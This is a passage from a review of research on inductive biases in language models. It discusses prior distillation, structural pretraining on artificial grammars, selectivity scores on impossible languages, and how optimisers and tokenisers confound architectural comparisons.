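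The tuned networks needed a tenth as many examples as ordinary ones to learn new formal languages, but this saving did not carry over to English. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, the tuned networks had an average perplexity of 19.66 and the ordinary ones 19.75, a difference of less than 0.01 bits per token. McCoy and Griffiths point out that a bias matters less when there is plenty of evidence. The tuned networks often had a clearer advantage when trained on less text, and they usually handled repeated structures better, as in "the book on the chair in the room is blue".

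McCoy and Griffiths also removed single building blocks from the prior. Without the block for repetition, the networks needed more examples to learn formal languages that depend on it. This is good evidence that the method transfers the intended bias. The effects on English were harder to predict. For example, removing a block that links distant parts of a string also made the networks worse at repeated structures. It did not change how much a sentence helped them predict an identical one after it, although McCoy and Griffiths had expected it to.

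Bowers and Mitchell object that the distilled prior "does not make LMs much more data efficient". This is fair for the full English corpus, where the gain was tiny, but they overlook the larger gains with less text. In a separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), Bowers also argues that earlier attempts to learn language without built-in linguistic biases gave models easier tasks and more data than children get. The English corpus was not too large, though, since children probably hear that many words by about the age of four.

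It is also unclear whether the networks acquired a prior or just a useful mechanism. Goodale and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that tuning a network on a single formal language can help as much as tuning it on 5,000, provided that the language encourages a useful mechanism such as a counter. A single language can hardly teach a network which of thousands are more probable, so the benefit in that case probably came from the mechanism rather than a prior.

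Counting also shows that a model can fail to learn because training does not reach a solution its architecture allows. Well and colleagues note that an LSTM can, in principle, count perfectly, but the tuned LSTM's limit rose only from 38 a's after 1,000 training strings to 45 after 100,000.

### A bias modelled on universal grammar

Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, based their artificial language on Chomsky's theory of grammar. Its strings consist of brackets and grammatical labels, with no ordinary words. They represent phrases inside other phrases, agreement between subjects and verbs, and phrases that have moved to the front of a sentence, as question words do in English. The researchers trained a transformer with a billion parameters on these strings for 500 steps, then on English web text for 25,000 steps. They measured how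 much training this saved:

saving = 1 − (steps on artificial strings + steps on English to match the ordinary model) / steps on English for the ordinary model

In one run, the network needed 15,755 steps on English to match an ordinary model trained for 25,000. Adding the 500 preliminary steps gives 16,255, a saving of 35%. The average saving was 29%, the same as after practice with crossing brackets. The network learned faster but did not end up with better grammar, scoring 75.5% on a test of English grammar compared with 75.8% for the ordinary model.

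Mita and colleagues then trained networks on altered English and calculated a selectivity score:

selectivity = loss on the impossible language − loss on English

A positive score means that English was easier than the altered version. All the networks had positive scores for a fixed shuffle. For full reversal, the score was about zero after training on crossing brackets but clearly positive after training on the grammatical strings. When the marker came four words after the verb, every network had a negative score, as if the counting rule had made the altered version easier than English.

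The extra markers are a more likely cause of the negative scores than the one Mita and colleagues give, transformers' ability to connect distant words. That ability could explain why a counting rule did no harm, but not why it helped. The markers could have helped because easily predicted tokens lower the average loss. If the English text had no matching markers, adding one perfectly predictable marker to a sentence of 20 tokens with an average loss of 3.6 would by itself give a score of −0.17. Kallini and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same markers in both languages.

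The positive score for reversal is also hard to interpret as a human-like bias. Phrases in the artificial strings always move to the left, so the network may have learned a bias toward structures that run in one direction. But reversed English resembles Japanese in word order, so the same bias might make Japanese harder for the network to learn. Mita and colleagues tested only English and acknowledge that the method may not speed up learning for languages like Japanese.

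Another of their experiments suggests that the saving does not depend on the details of the grammatical theory. They made a simpler language out of brackets, with special tokens to show where each kind of link occurs, and it saved 31%. A language with the same kinds of link in random order, and no special tokens, saved less. The special tokens may have helped the network learn which brackets belong together, but they also enlarged the vocabulary, which could have had its own effects.

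### What remains tangled

The measured effect of an architecture can depend on the optimiser. In this invented example, two architectures are each trained on English and on an altered version of English, using two learning-rate schedules. The table shows the difference in loss between the two languages.

| | Learning rate falls over time | Learning rate stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
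| Design B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The architectural effect is 0.1 with one schedule and 0.3 with the other, and neither figure is more correct. In the study of 6,000 models, Teney and colleagues similarly found that the advantage of their tuned designs grew much larger when they instead kept the learning rate constant and averaged several checkpoints. Engineers also developed the usual settings for standard transformers, so using them for every design can put a new one at a disadvantage.

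The tokeniser matters too. Curves that Teney and colleagues tuned on English text split into single characters did not work well for English text split into larger pieces. A design that seems to suit a language may therefore suit only a particular way of splitting it into tokens.

Initialisation is even harder to separate from architecture. As the experiment with frozen weights illustrates, two networks with identical random weights can compute different functions if their activation functions differ. Structural pretraining instead keeps the architecture and changes the starting weights, so it can show that a bias helps a transformer but not which design change would provide that bias. Researchers can at most test each design with several optimisers, tokenisers and random seeds, and report how much its effect varies.

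### A helpful bias need not be a human one

Crossing brackets saved as much training as strings based on Chomsky's grammar did, although the two represent very different ideas about what a learner needs. We therefore can't tell from the saving alone which is closer to a human bias, or whether either is close to one. Training on brackets might only make up for a weakness that transformers have and people don't.

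McCoy and Griffiths accept this limit. They use their procedure only to create a network with a chosen bias, and do not claim that people acquired their biases the same way. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky likewise say that their results are compatible with biases that are innate, learned from experience or due to the demands of communication.

These experiments are better at showing that a bias is unnecessary than at showing that children have it. If a network without the bias learns a rule from as many words of text as a child hears, the bias is not essential for learning that rule from text. If the network succeeds only after researchers add the bias, other biases might have worked as well, and children may rely on one of those.

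A stronger test would use human results that played no part in choosing the bias. Researchers could select several artificial languages that speed up the learning of English equally, train a network on each, and then give the networks the same miniature languages that children learned in the experiments on harmonic order. If only one network changed non-harmonic patterns into harmonic ones as the children did, its bias would be a better candidate for a human bias.
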